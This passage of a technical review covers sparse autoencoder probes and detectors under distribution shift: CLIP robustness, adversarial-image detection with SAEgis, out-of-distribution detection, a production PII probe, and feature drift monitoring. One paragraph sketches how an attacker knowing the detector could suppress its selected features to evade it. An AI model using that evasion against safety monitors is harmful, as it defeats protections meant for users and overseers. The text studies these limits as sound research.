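SAEs can also make an image classifier more robust without their features serving as its inputs. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet usually raises its accuracy on ordinary images and lowers it on shifted ones. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) adds two penalties during fine-tuning. One penalises changes in the image vector that the SAE's decoder directions can't express. The other penalises features that fire on an image but did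 not fire on it in the original model. The model can then give more weight to "ladder" and less to "red paint" when recognising a fire engine, but the penalties discourage it from adding unrelated features.

Morelli and colleagues report that this matches or beats the best existing methods on ImageNet and its shifted versions. They also acknowledge that a plain penalty on any change to the vector recovers most of the robustness, so the SAE's contribution is modest. The final classifier doesn't use the SAE, which avoids a problem: an SAE trained on the original CLIP fits an ordinarily fine-tuned CLIP badly (see the next section).

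### Transferred adversarial images

The idea that sparse codes resist adversarial images is older than the current interest in SAEs. In *Classifiers Based on Deep Sparse Coding Architectures*, Springer, Strauss and colleagues (2018) used a network that computes its code for each image by repeated optimisation, with feedback from higher layers to lower ones. They trained a linear classifier on top of it to tell photographs of the actress Halle Berry from photographs of other people.

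In one experiment, researchers made adversarial images with a white-box attack on DenseNet121, a conventional network, then tested four other conventional networks and a sparse-coding model on them. The conventional networks did much worse than on the original photographs, while the sparse-coding model's accuracy hardly changed. The test set had only 150 images.

The claim covered only attacks made for a different model. Springer and colleagues did not run a direct gradient attack on their own model because its gradient is hard to compute. When they estimated the gradient by changing one pixel at a time, the resulting images fooled the model. All the conventional networks, including the one used to make the attack, started from weights trained on ImageNet, whereas the sparse-coding model had learned from faces paired with names. An attack may transfer poorly between models trained so differently,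 whether or not one of them is sparse.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes 10,000 images that fooled a CLIP model after small changes to their pixels. SAEs inserted into CLIP may have filtered out some of the adversarial noise, but the model still misclassified most of the images. This test was harder than the one in 2018 because the attack was made for the same CLIP model. Saiyed and colleagues reported a link between sparsity and robustness in language models, but, like the 2018 test, their evidence comes only from transferred attacks. None of these models has a proven safe radius like the one for sparse PCA.

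SAEs have done better against typographic attacks, which put a misleading word in the picture. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, suppressing 495 of 49,152 features beat the best existing defence on one of three benchmarks and was competitive on the other two. The suppression lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. The existing defence changes CLIP's text input, and combining the two methods gave the best results on all three benchmarks. Suppressing features probably suits typographic attacks because a few features can represent text in an image, while a pixel-level attack has no such obvious concept to remove.

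### Detecting adversarial images with SAEgis

One can try to detect altered images instead of classifying them correctly. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents SAEgis, a detector for vision-language models (VLMs). These models answer questions about images, and an adversarial image can make them describe something that isn't there.

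The detector uses a TopK SAE with 32,768 features inside Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. It works as follows:

1. Run 800 clean and 100 adversarial images through the model. For each image, score every feature by its highest value on any image token, multiplied by log(1 + the number of tokens on which it fires).
2. Subtract each feature's average score on clean images from its average on adversarial ones, and keep the 256 features with the largest differences.
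3. For a new image, count how many of the 256 features fire on each token and average the counts.
4. Flag the image if this average exceeds a threshold, which is set so that only 2% of 100 other clean images exceed it.

The logarithm keeps features that fire on many tokens from dominating. A feature that peaks at 2 and fires on 100 tokens scores about 9.2, and one that peaks at 6 on a single token scores about 4.2. Without the logarithm, the scores would be 200 and 6. Ten adversarial examples were enough for an F1 of around 80% in one test, but recall, the share of adversarial images that the detector catches, was unstable with fewer than 128 features.

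The main baseline is a dense detector that compares an image's activations with the average clean and average adversarial activations. Another baseline, PIP, trains a classifier on the model's attention patterns in response to an irrelevant question about the image. SAEgis and the dense detector each have a version that uses one layer and another that averages over three.

The tests used two datasets of everyday images, one of medical images, and three attack methods. "Cross-domain" means the detector was built on everyday images and tested on medical ones, or the reverse. Precision is the share of flagged images that are adversarial. The last column shows the change in F1 when the detector was built with an older attack, SSA-CWA, and tested on two newer ones. All figures are averages, in percent or percentage points.

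| Detector | In-domain F1 | Cross-domain F1 | Cross-domain precision | Cross-domain recall | Change in F1 on new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, one layer | 93.0 | 75.1 | 67.8 | 92.5 | −40.9 |
| Dense, three layers | 98.0 | 82.2 | 71.4 | 99.9 | +0.4 |
| PIP | 95.0 | 79.4 | 96.8 | 70.4 | −4.7 |
| SAEgis, one layer | 93.7 | 88.4 | 93.3 | 85.3 | −36.3 |
| SAEgis, three layers | 97.3 | 94.4 | 93.1 | 96.2 | +0.1 |

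On familiar images, the three-layer dense detector slightly outperformed SAEgis. On a new kind of image, SAEgis led by 12 points, the largest advantage for SAE features in any comparison so far. On new attacks, both three-layer detectors held up, so SAE features added nothing. The one-layer versions failed badly. The one-layer SAEgis caught 95% of M-Attack images on one dataset when built with that attack, but only 35% when built with SSA-CWA. Reading the model's first vision layer instead raised the 35% to 91%, perhaps because low-level texture changes are similar across attacks. The two newer attacks activate nearly the same features in that layer, so testing on both gives little more evidence than testing on one.

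#### How much of the lead comes from the threshold

The dense detector raised too many false alarms across domains. When built on medical images and tested on everyday ones, the three-layer version flagged up to 96 of 100 clean images. It also caught every adversarial image, which suggests that its scores had shifted past the threshold. It may still have ranked adversarial images above clean ones, but the paper reports no AUC. SAEgis raised fewer false alarms, but in its worst case it still flagged 22 of 100 clean images, far above the target of 2.

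Resetting either detector's threshold on a hundred clean images from the new source could probably fix much of this, and it requires no adversarial examples. It wouldn't help where clean and adversarial scores overlap, as they did for the one-layer SAEgis on a new attack.

The dense baseline was also at a disadvantage. The researchers chose the three layers by testing SAEs at nine places in the model, on one of the cross-domain settings that appear in the final results, then used the same layers for the dense detector. The dense detector also only compares averages, and a trained linear probe might have transferred better or worse.

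#### An adversary who knows about the detector

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* doesn't test SAEgis against attackers who try to avoid detection. The three attacks it uses were designed only to fool vision-language models. An attacker with the weights of the model and the SAE could add a loss term that lowers the pre-activations of the 256 selected features. Li and colleagues' edits to text suggest that individual features are easy to switch off, but suppressing most of the 256 on hundreds of tokens while still fooling the model may be much harder. Until someone tests such an attack, the results apply only to attackers who don't know that the detector exists.

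### Detecting shifted images

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use SAE features to flag images that differ from a classifier's training data, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. Their method, SAID, trains TopK SAEs at several layers of an ImageNet classifier and stores the average code of each class at each layer. For a new image, it takes the class that the classifier predicts and computes the cosine similarity between the image's code z and that class's average code μ:

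similarity = (z · μ) / (‖z‖ ‖μ‖)

SAID averages the similarity over the layers and flags the image if the average is below a threshold. Suppose the average code for "dog" is 4 for fur, 3 for muzzle and 0 for water. A faint photograph of a dog with the code (2, 1.5, 0) has a similarity of 1, because similarity depends only on the proportions between the features. An image with the code (0, 3, 4) that the classifier also calls a dog has a similarity of 0.36, so SAID would flag it at a threshold of 0.6.

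Karmacharya and colleagues tested two kinds of shift. Under semantic shift, the images belong to none of the classifier's classes, such as handwritten digits shown to an ImageNet model. Under covariate shift, the images show familiar classes in an altered form, such as blurred photographs or drawings. They compared SAID with seven existing detectors on a vision transformer (ViT) and a ResNet.

For semantic shift on the ViT, SAID separated ordinary images from shifted ones with an average AUC of 0.924, against 0.894 for the best baseline. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, SAID also accepted 26.4% of shifted images, against 33.9% for the best baseline. Most of the gain came from images very unlike ImageNet, such as digits, clothing, textures and medical images. On the two sets closest to ImageNet, SAID roughly tied with the best baseline. On the ResNet, its average AUC was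 0.896, against 0.893 for the best baseline, and it accepted slightly more shifted images than the best baseline did.

For covariate shift, SAID had the best average on both models, though its lead was smaller on the ResNet. Early layers were better for detecting corrupted images, and the last layer was better for detecting artistic renditions.

Some of SAID's performance came from using earlier layers rather than from the SAE. Adding those layers also helped KNN, a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training images, whether it used SAE codes or raw activations. KNN gained more from them than SAID did, but SAID still scored higher overall and only needs to store one average code per class and layer. SAID's SAEs were not very sparse, with up to 384 of 2,048 features firing on the ViT.

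#### Flagging an image is not classifying it

Flagging an input is the right response to semantic shift, because no ImageNet class is correct for a handwritten digit, for example. Under covariate shift, one of the classes is still correct, and the classifier may well choose it. Olson and colleagues found that the linear classifier on DINOv2's raw activations labelled about 75% of the artistic renditions correctly, so a detector that flagged all of them as shifted would reject about three correct answers for every wrong one.

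A feature that changes a lot under a shift is useful for detecting the shift but bad for classifying the shifted image, because the classifier learned its weights from the feature's old behaviour. Karmacharya and colleagues found signs of such changes. They used a vision-language model to judge whether the descriptions of each image's strongest features fitted the image. The descriptions fitted less often on shifted images, including those from familiar classes, and the gap was larger in later layers. Good detection under covariate shift may therefore be a sign that SAE probes will classify the shifted images poorly.

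SAID also flags some ordinary images. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images come from an unfamiliar source and the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary ones. At its average rate on the ViT under semantic shift, SAID would flag about 74 of the shifted images and 45 of the ordinary ones, so more than a third of its alarms would be false. The study doesn't report the classifier's accuracy on the images that SAID accepts, which someone would need to know to decide whether to add the detector.

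## Production data, passing time and updated models

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, uses SAE probes in a live product to look for personal information in the messages customers send to its AI agent. The company can then filter this information out before further processing. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the trial that led to this deployment, in which SAE probes performed better on real messages than probes on raw activations did. Goodfire has a commercial interest in that result because it sells an interpretability platform, Ember, which it advertises with this trial in *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*.

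### The Rakuten trial

Goodfire trained the probes on synthetic messages written by a language model to avoid training on customers' personal data. The real messages were in English and Japanese. They varied more in format and length than the synthetic ones and contained names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in different proportions.

The probes read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small "sidecar" model that runs alongside the agent. Goodfire trained an SAE with 32,768 features on the sidecar's layer 12, using web text in both languages. A classifier labels every token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. In most of the earlier comparisons, a probe gave one answer for the whole text.

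Goodfire compared its SAE probe with a probe on the raw activations, two attention probes (one on raw activations and one on SAE features), and DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned for the task. It judged the detectors mainly by recall, since a missed address is worse than a false alarm. An exact match requires the detector to flag exactly the right tokens. A partial match requires it to flag at least half of those tokens as personal information of any kind.

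On the real messages, the SAE probe had better recall than the activation probe and both attention probes, and its recall fell less from synthetic to real data. Its recall equalled DeBERTa's for exact matches but was lower for partial matches, so DeBERTa missed fewer items entirely. Goodfire shows the recall figures only in charts, and neither of its two accounts gives error rates from after the deployment.

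Goodfire still recommends probes over a fine-tuned model in some settings, because a company that already runs a sidecar can add more probes at almost no cost. It also found that detecting personal information with the SAE probe was about 10 times cheaper than with GPT-5 Mini and about 500 times cheaper than with Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy. The saving comes from using a small model, so it applies equally to the activation probe.

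#### Different classifiers for different inputs

Goodfire tried three kinds of classifier and kept the best one for each kind of input. For SAE features, this was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. For raw activations, it was XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Goodfire also reports results for a random forest on raw activations, which allows a closer comparison with the SAE features.

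However, decision trees suit SAE features better than raw activations, because each step in a tree compares a single entry with a cut-off. Suppose a token belongs to a name when the first entry of its activation vector exceeds the second by 1, as in (3, 2) and (1, 0), and doesn't when the two are equal, as in (3, 3) and (1, 1). No single cut-off on either entry separates the two groups. A tree can separate them with several cut-offs, but these would misclassify a new name token at (5, 4). If an SAE feature computes the difference between the entries, the tree needs only one cut-off. A logistic regression on the raw activations also needs only one, because it can subtract one entry from the other.

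Goodfire tried three classifiers, including logistic regression, so the comparison may have been fair to the activation probe. But the post doesn't report how much worse logistic regression did, or which data Goodfire used to choose the classifier. If Goodfire used synthetic messages, logistic regression might have done worse on those and still transferred better to real ones. The choice of classifier mattered, since the attention probe on SAE features did worse than the random forest on the same features.

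#### Why the result differs from earlier ones

Goodfire was surprised that its SAE probes won, given the results of Kantamneni and colleagues and of Smith and colleagues. It offers four possible reasons and has partly tested two.

Goodfire suggests that the shift from synthetic to real messages was larger than the shifts in earlier work. It tested the probes at three distances from the training data: on synthetic messages like those in training, on a mixture that included synthetic messages closer in format to the real ones, and on the real ones. The SAE probe held up best across all three. But no common scale relates these distances to the earlier shifts. Size alone is also unlikely to explain the SAE probe's advantage, because in DeepMind's test of harmful intent, the SAE probes fell further behind the dense probe as the test data became less like the training data.

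Goodfire's SAE was also small for its model, with 8 features per entry of the activation vector, while most earlier SAEs had 32. Larger SAEs tend to split a concept into several narrow features, and Goodfire expects these to generalise worse when a probe has little training data. Goodfire didn't test the effect of SAE size separately. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the number of features hardly mattered on ordinary test data.

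Classifying single tokens instead of whole texts might also favour SAE features. Nobody has tested this by running both tasks on the same model and SAE.

The last suggested reason is language. Llama 3.1 does not officially support Japanese, and on data like the training data, the SAE probes beat the activation probes on Japanese and mixed-language text but not on English. However, Goodfire changed not only the language but also the setup, using the instruction-tuned version of Llama, a different SAE design and 32 features per entry for Japanese.

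Kantamneni and colleagues tested translated prompts on three of their tasks, so Goodfire's statement that earlier work considered only English tasks isn't quite right. Their probes were trained only on labelled English examples, whereas Goodfire's training data included Japanese examples and its SAE had been trained on Japanese text. Goodfire's trial therefore supports using SAE probes for a language that the language model handles badly but the training data include, and doesn't show that English features transfer to Japanese.

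Goodfire also mislabelled between 1% and 50% of the training data, and the SAE probes generally did better than activation probes, even in English. Kantamneni and colleagues found no such benefit, perhaps because the kind of error was different. Goodfire changed a token's label from one type of personal information to another, such as from a name to an address, so the labels still distinguished personal information from everything else.

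#### Probes on Gemini

The strongest evidence on activation probes at a comparable scale comes from Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in user inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read activations that the model computes anyway, so they need even less extra compute than a sidecar. Their main weakness was that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones. Training on long inputs helped but cost more than ten times as much for similar results.

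Goodfire avoided this problem by splitting every message into chunks of at most 128 tokens, with an overlap of 32. It says that activations grow as the text gets longer, which can disrupt a probe. Splitting works for an email address, which fits into a few tokens, but it might not work for an attack plan that only becomes clear over several pages. Neither trial shows whether SAE features would have helped on long inputs.

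### Data from a later period

Ordinary classifiers often get worse as people start writing about other things, and a detector that works when a company installs it can too. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews work in which models did worse on later data than on a random sample from the training period, with most of the drop in the smaller classes. It also cites a study in which some words switched between positive and negative over the years, which hurt sentiment classifiers trained on old reviews.

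No published study seems to have tested an SAE probe and a dense probe over successive periods without updating them. Three studies come close by training a classifier on SAE features from one period and testing it on a later one.

#### Later research papers

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained classifiers to sort arXiv papers into eight subject areas and tested them on papers from later years. They compared five kinds of SAE on the same layer of a Qwen model. Two were ordinary SAEs that encode one token at a time, and the other three encode the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens.

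The best of the five, Cross-Chunk, was 82.9% accurate on the later papers, where guessing would give 12.5%. It is trained so that its code for one passage predicts the average activation of a neighbouring passage in the same document. Exact wording rarely carries over between passages, so this favours features that represent the subject. That should make a probe less sensitive to changes in vocabulary, and a related test supports this. Wang and colleagues rewrote texts about people abandoning a plan to remove cue words such as "wait". A feature from another of the passage-level SAEs recognised 66% of the rewritten texts, while features from the ordinary SAEs recognised fewer than 5%.

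The main results compare SAE designs and don't include a dense probe on the later papers. They also don't compare the 82.9% accuracy with accuracy on held-out papers from the training years, so they don't show how much accuracy fell over time. The SAEs were trained on the Pile, which contains arXiv papers.

#### Earnings calls

In *SAE-FiRE*, Zhang, Liu and Du (2025) tried to predict from earnings call transcripts whether a company's next profits would be clearly above or below analysts' forecasts. They trained on 6,147 calls from 2012 and 2013 and tested on 1,389 from the second half of 2014. They summed each SAE feature over all the tokens in a call, kept the 1,500 most useful features and fitted a logistic regression.

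With Gemma-2-2B, this SAE probe had an AUC of 0.657, compared with 0.628 for a logistic regression on raw activations and 0.634 for a small neural network on them. Its lead of 0.023 over the neural network is small for a test of this size, in which a single AUC has a standard error of at least 0.015. The comparison also favoured the SAE probe, which read every token of transcripts averaging more than 8,000 words and used a middle layer, while the dense probes read only the last token and used the final layer. When Zhang and colleagues moved the SAE probe, its AUC fell to 0.632 at an earlier layer and 0.635 at a later one, about the same as the neural network's.

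The paper also describes the split inconsistently. It gives the test period as the second half of 2014, but it also describes a random division of the 2014 calls and, elsewhere, a 2011 test set. There is no test on unseen calls from 2012 and 2013, so the AUC of 0.657 could reflect a hard task, a classifier that has become less accurate over time, or both.

#### Financial news

Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, used Reuters news alerts from 2015 to 2024. At the start of each year, they fitted a logistic regression on the previous four years to predict from an alert about a company whether its share price would rise. They used the predictions for the new year to choose which shares to buy and which to bet against. They never refitted the SAE, a Gemma Scope SAE for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B.

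They used the 7,278 of its 131,072 features that responded most clearly to economic topics. The Sharpe ratio in the table is the resulting portfolio's average return divided by how much the return varies, scaled to one year. This version of the portfolio gives every share equal weight.

| Classifier input | Accuracy | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, final layer | 50.90% | 3.67 |
| 10 SAE features | 50.92% | 3.44 |
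| 50 SAE features | 51.14% | 3.84 |
| 7,278 SAE features | 51.45% | 5.22 |

The features were about half a percentage point more accurate than the raw activations on later data, even though nobody updated the SAE. A portfolio that combines many weak predictions can turn that small gain into a large difference in return.

The results for 10 and 50 features are slightly too optimistic. To keep the sets the same in every year, Chen and colleagues ranked the features by their average weight over all the training periods, so the choice for an early year depends partly on later news. The full set doesn't have this problem. As with the earnings calls, the dense classifier used the final layer and the SAE an earlier one, so part of the lead may come from the difference in layers.

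The study also can't show how the classifier would perform over a longer period, because it was never more than a year old. Gemma 2 and its SAEs date from 2024, so both could have learned from text written after most of the events in the test. Chen and colleagues point out that any such contamination affects the SAE features and the raw activations alike. The comparison between them is therefore still fair, but the results may not reliably show how well either would do on news about events that weren't in the training data.

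### How to test for decay over time

A proper test has to fix the dates of the SAE's training text, the classifier's training labels and the test data. *When Price Charts Rhyme* (2026), a study of stock-price charts, does this for its SAE, which it trains on data from 1993 to 2000 and freezes before the test period begins in 2001. It also selects features related to returns without using outcomes from the test year or later. However, it uses the SAE to interpret its predictions, not to compare two kinds of classifier.

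*LAMDA* (2025), a benchmark for detecting malicious Android apps, has suitable splits for testing classifiers over time. Its detectors train on data from two early years, with the last month of each held out as a same-period test set. A second test set covers 2016 and 2017, and a third covers 2018 to 2025. The same-period set provides a baseline, and the two later sets show whether the loss in performance grows with time.

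Applied to SAE probes, the test would run as follows:

1. Train an SAE on text from before a cut-off date, and train an SAE probe and a strong dense probe on the same labelled texts from that period.
2. Test both on unseen texts from that period and then, unchanged, on each later period.
3. Refit both probes on labelled texts from just before each test period, but keep the old SAE.
4. Retrain the SAE on recent text as well, and fit a new probe on its features.

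Made-up results show how to read it:

| Probe | AUC, same period | AUC, one year later | AUC, three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, unchanged | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| SAE, unchanged | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Dense, refitted | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| SAE probe refitted, old SAE | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| SAE probe refitted, new SAE | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

In this example, the SAE probe loses 0.15 in three years. Refitting the probe recovers 0.09, so most of the loss came from an outdated choice of features or outdated weights. A new SAE recovers another 0.05, which means the old one encoded recent text badly. Someone who could refit the probe but not the SAE would do better with the dense probe.

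An old probe can't be reused with a new SAE trained from scratch, because the probe's weights are tied to specific features and a second training run produces different ones. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) trained SAEs on a small model of patient records, and only 21% of the features reappeared with a different random starting point. Fine-tuning the old SAE might preserve more features, but that would need testing.

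Dates in the text can also mislead a probe. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to recognise facts that have changed since a model's training. Because such facts mostly come up in questions about recent years, a probe could do well partly by detecting which year the prompt mentions. The same could happen in a spam filter if scams were more common in 2024 than in 2023. An SAE probably has features that fire on particular years, and a probe that chose one would look accurate until it was used on text from later years. To avoid this, one could remove the dates or balance them between the classes.

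### When the model beneath the SAE changes

Developers also update the language model. The same text then produces different activations, even though the SAE and the probe have not changed. This affects the probe in much the same way as a shift in the inputs.

#### Adapted CLIP models

A study at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift*, tests this with CLIP. LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding small adjustments to its weights instead of changing all of them. The study compares three configurations:

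- the original CLIP with a general-purpose SAE trained on it;
- the adapted CLIP with the same SAE;
- the adapted CLIP with a new SAE trained on its activations for the target images.

The general-purpose SAE became less reliable as the target images looked less like ImageNet photographs. Reconstruction and classification from the reconstructed activations both got worse. The number of features that fired and the set of features in use also changed, and features became worse at distinguishing between classes. A new SAE recovered much of what was lost.

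The three configurations don't separate the effect of the new images from that of the adapted model. An SAE trained mostly on ordinary photographs might encode unusual images badly even with the original CLIP. A fourth configuration, with the original CLIP and an SAE trained on the target images, would help separate the two effects. The accuracy figures also come from a classifier applied to the SAE's reconstruction, so a probe on a few selected features could lose more or less accuracy.

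The study also introduces a domain-aware monosemanticity score. A monosemantic feature responds to only one concept, and the usual scores are based on the images on which a feature fires most strongly. A feature with a value of 9 on ten satellite images of harbours and 1 on nearly every other satellite image would therefore score highly. The new score penalises features that fire on many images without distinguishing between them. This also matters for classification, because a detector that flags any input on which the feature fires, like the toxicity rule in *Qwen-Scope*, would label nearly every satellite image a harbour.

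Some kinds of adaptation do less harm. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* examines prompt-based adaptation, which trains extra inputs to CLIP and leaves its original weights unchanged. The SAE's features fired only slightly differently afterward, and concepts already present in the original model explained most of the gain in accuracy. A developer who controls the fine-tuning could also try to preserve the features. The penalties that Morelli and colleagues designed to keep CLIP accurate on shifted images might keep an existing SAE probe working.

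#### From base models to chat models

Chat models are fine-tuned versions of base models, which only continue text. Training a new SAE for each version takes a lot of compute, so researchers often reuse the base model's SAE. For example, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applies a 2.1-million-feature SAE trained on the base version of GPT-4o to conversations with later versions.

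The usual test of reusing an SAE on an updated model replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token. By that measure, reuse works well. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) took an SAE trained on the base version of Gemma-2-2B and found that it added 0.863 to the base model's prediction loss and 0.886 to the chat model's, a difference of under 3%. That test used web text, which resembles the SAE's training data more than conversations do.

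*Gemma Scope* (2024) compared SAEs trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, testing both on 1,024 responses written by the chat model. The base SAEs raised the prediction loss almost as little as the chat SAEs, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately. The paper suggests this is because fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses features it already has, and adds some chat-specific features that matter little for predicting the next token.

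Layers near the end of a model may be an exception. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a language model that fills in a text in several passes instead of writing it from left to right. SAEs trained on its base version worked in the chat version at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23 but did clearly worse at layer 27, the deepest tested.

A good result on next-token prediction doesn't guarantee that a classifier will keep working. The toy spam filter's score is 0.4 × A − 1.1 × B + 0.5, where A is an offer of money and B a greeting by name. A message with A at 4 and B at 1 scores 1.0, so the filter marks it as spam. If fine-tuning makes the model represent greetings twice as strongly, the SAE still reconstructs the activation well, because it scales the greeting direction by 2 instead of 1. But the score drops to −0.1, and the filter lets the message through. The explanation in *Gemma Scope* would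 predict this kind of change.

Chat-specific features that have little effect on next-token prediction might be the ones a safety classifier needs. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fine-tuned Gemma Scope SAEs on a million real conversations and found only a slight improvement in prediction loss, which it describes as unimportant. Similar fine-tuning by Smith and colleagues closed about half of the gap between their SAE probes and the dense probe. The two experiments used different models and layers, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that prediction loss is a poor guide to how well SAE probes will work.

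Dense probes have the same problem after an update, since their weights were also fitted to the old model's activations. One could compare the two kinds of probe by training both on the original model, running them unchanged on the updated one, and then refitting both. No such comparison seems to exist for language models.

A probe is easier to repair after a model update than after the data has drifted over time. The labels in the old training set remain correct, so a company can run the same texts through the updated model and refit the probe without labelling anything new. Rakuten avoids the problem by having its probes read a separate sidecar model, whose activations stay the same when the company replaces the agent's main model.

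## Measuring activation drift and the stability of feature–label links

Two changes can make an SAE probe worse on new data, and they call for different repairs. The probe's features may fire more or less often, or with different strength, which is activation drift. They may also lose their association with the label, meaning that they no longer fire much more on one class than on the other. Either change can occur without the other, so the size of the drop in performance doesn't show which repair is needed.

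### Measures that need no labels

We can measure drift in a feature by running samples of texts from the old and new domains through the model and the SAE, then comparing the feature's firing rate (the share of texts on which it fires) and mean strength (its average value on those texts). Both are worth recording. A feature that fires on 40% of texts with a mean strength of 2 and one that fires on 20% with a mean strength of 4 both average 0.8 overall, but the second misses at least half the texts that the first catches.

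A single number can also summarise how far the whole distribution of values has moved. *LatentDiff* (2026), a method for finding out how two large image collections differ, computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence for every SAE feature:

JS = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½ (p + q)

Here p and q are the distributions of the feature's values in the two collections, and KL(p ‖ m) is the sum of p · log₂(p / m) over all values. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no values in common. Features with a high divergence point to concepts found in only one collection.

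A paired measure is more sensitive when the texts are the same and only the language model has changed. *From Weights to Features* (2026) keeps the SAE fixed while it fine-tunes the model, and defines a feature's mean drift as the average absolute change in its value on the same inputs. Suppose a feature's values on two texts go from 2 and 4 to 4 and 2. Its firing rate and mean strength do not change, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero, but its mean drift is 2. The concept overlap ratio from the adversarial tests is also a paired measure, but it compares whole codes rather than single features.

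Two more measures, reconstruction error and L0, describe the SAE as a whole. The study of LoRA-adapted CLIP in the previous section used both. L0 is informative for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, but less so for a TopK SAE, which normally keeps the same number of features whatever the input.

Reconstruction error is a poor guide to how well a particular probe will work. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) adjusted an SAE's decoder to fit new text and left its encoder unchanged. On prompts meant to provoke false statements, replacing GPT-2's activations with the SAE's reconstruction changed the model's prediction loss by 0.0406 before the adjustment and 0.0017 after it. The feature values stayed the same, so a probe on them would have given the same answers either way. Reconstruction can also get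 worse because the new texts contain concepts unrelated to the label.

### Measures that need labels

With labelled texts from both domains, one can compute the firing rate within each class. Let t be the share of positives on which the feature fires and u the share of negatives. If the classifier uses only whether the feature fires, the AUC is

AUC = ½ + (t − u) / 2

A random positive outscores a random negative if the feature fires only on the positive, and a tie counts as half a win. Adding up these cases gives the formula. The formula doesn't include the share of positives in the data, so the AUC stays the same when only the class mix changes.

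Precision does depend on the mix. Two made-up features show how the measures come apart.

| | Feature A, old data | Feature A, new data | Feature B, old data | Feature B, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives in the data | 50% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Fires on positives | 80% | 80% | 80% | 45% |
| Fires on negatives | 5% | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| Overall firing rate | 42.5% | 12.5% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
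| Precision | 94% | 64% | 94% | 53% |
| AUC | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.525 |

Feature A still fires on 80% of positives and 5% of negatives, but positives now make up only 10% of the data. Its new firing rate is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 5% = 12.5%. Positives account for 8 of those 12.5 points, so its precision is 8 / 12.5 = 64%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between its old and new firing patterns is 0.085. Feature B is now almost useless, although its divergence is exactly zero.

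Drift is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a classifier to fail. A monitor that tracks firing rates would flag A, which still separates the classes as well as before, and miss B.

### How much a monitor without labels can see

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains why a monitor that doesn't use labels can't detect a change that affects only the rule linking inputs to labels. Everything such a monitor computes is a function of the inputs, so if their distribution stays the same, the distribution of its readings does too. In tests in two domains, this kind of change left every label-free measure unchanged.

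Feature B may not be such a pure case. If it stopped firing on some positive examples because their wording changed, other features probably changed as well, and monitoring the whole code could detect that. It still wouldn't show whether the change had hurt the probe.

Even a visible drift in firing rate is ambiguous. Suppose classes stay balanced but a feature now fires on only 20% of positives and still on 5% of negatives. Its firing rate is then 12.5%, the same as feature A's, but its AUC has dropped to 0.575. Its precision is 80%, higher than feature A's 64%, so precision alone would wrongly suggest that feature A is the weaker one.

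In a simulation from *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), label-free monitors tracked the 22 input variables of an ordinary classifier and raised an alert when the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence exceeded 0.1. They raised occasional alerts before any drift began, because with 22 variables, one is likely to exceed the threshold by chance. The alerts didn't follow the real drift, while the classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70.

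Labels solve this only if they arrive in time. In the same simulation, 300 cases came in per day and the drift advanced one step every 500 cases, so labels that arrived a week late were about four steps out of date.

A few labelled texts can be enough to detect a large drop in AUC. With 20 positives and 20 negatives from the new data, the standard error of feature B's new AUC is about 0.08, and the fall from 0.875 to 0.525 is more than four times that. This drop could not be detected from feature B's firing rate, even with a million unlabelled texts.

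### What each outcome suggests

| Firing rate | Link with the label | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Stable | Nothing that matters to this feature has changed | Leave the probe alone and keep labelling a small sample |
| Drifts | Stable | The class mix has changed (feature A), or the feature fires more or less strongly | Recalibrate the probe |
| Steady | Weaker | The feature responds to something else in the new texts, or annotators apply the label differently (feature B) | Reselect features using labels from the new domain |
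| Drifts | Weaker | The feature covers only part of the concept (the "living room" feature), the SAE encodes the new texts badly, or the model's activations at that layer have lost the concept | Reselect features, then retrain the SAE, then change the layer |

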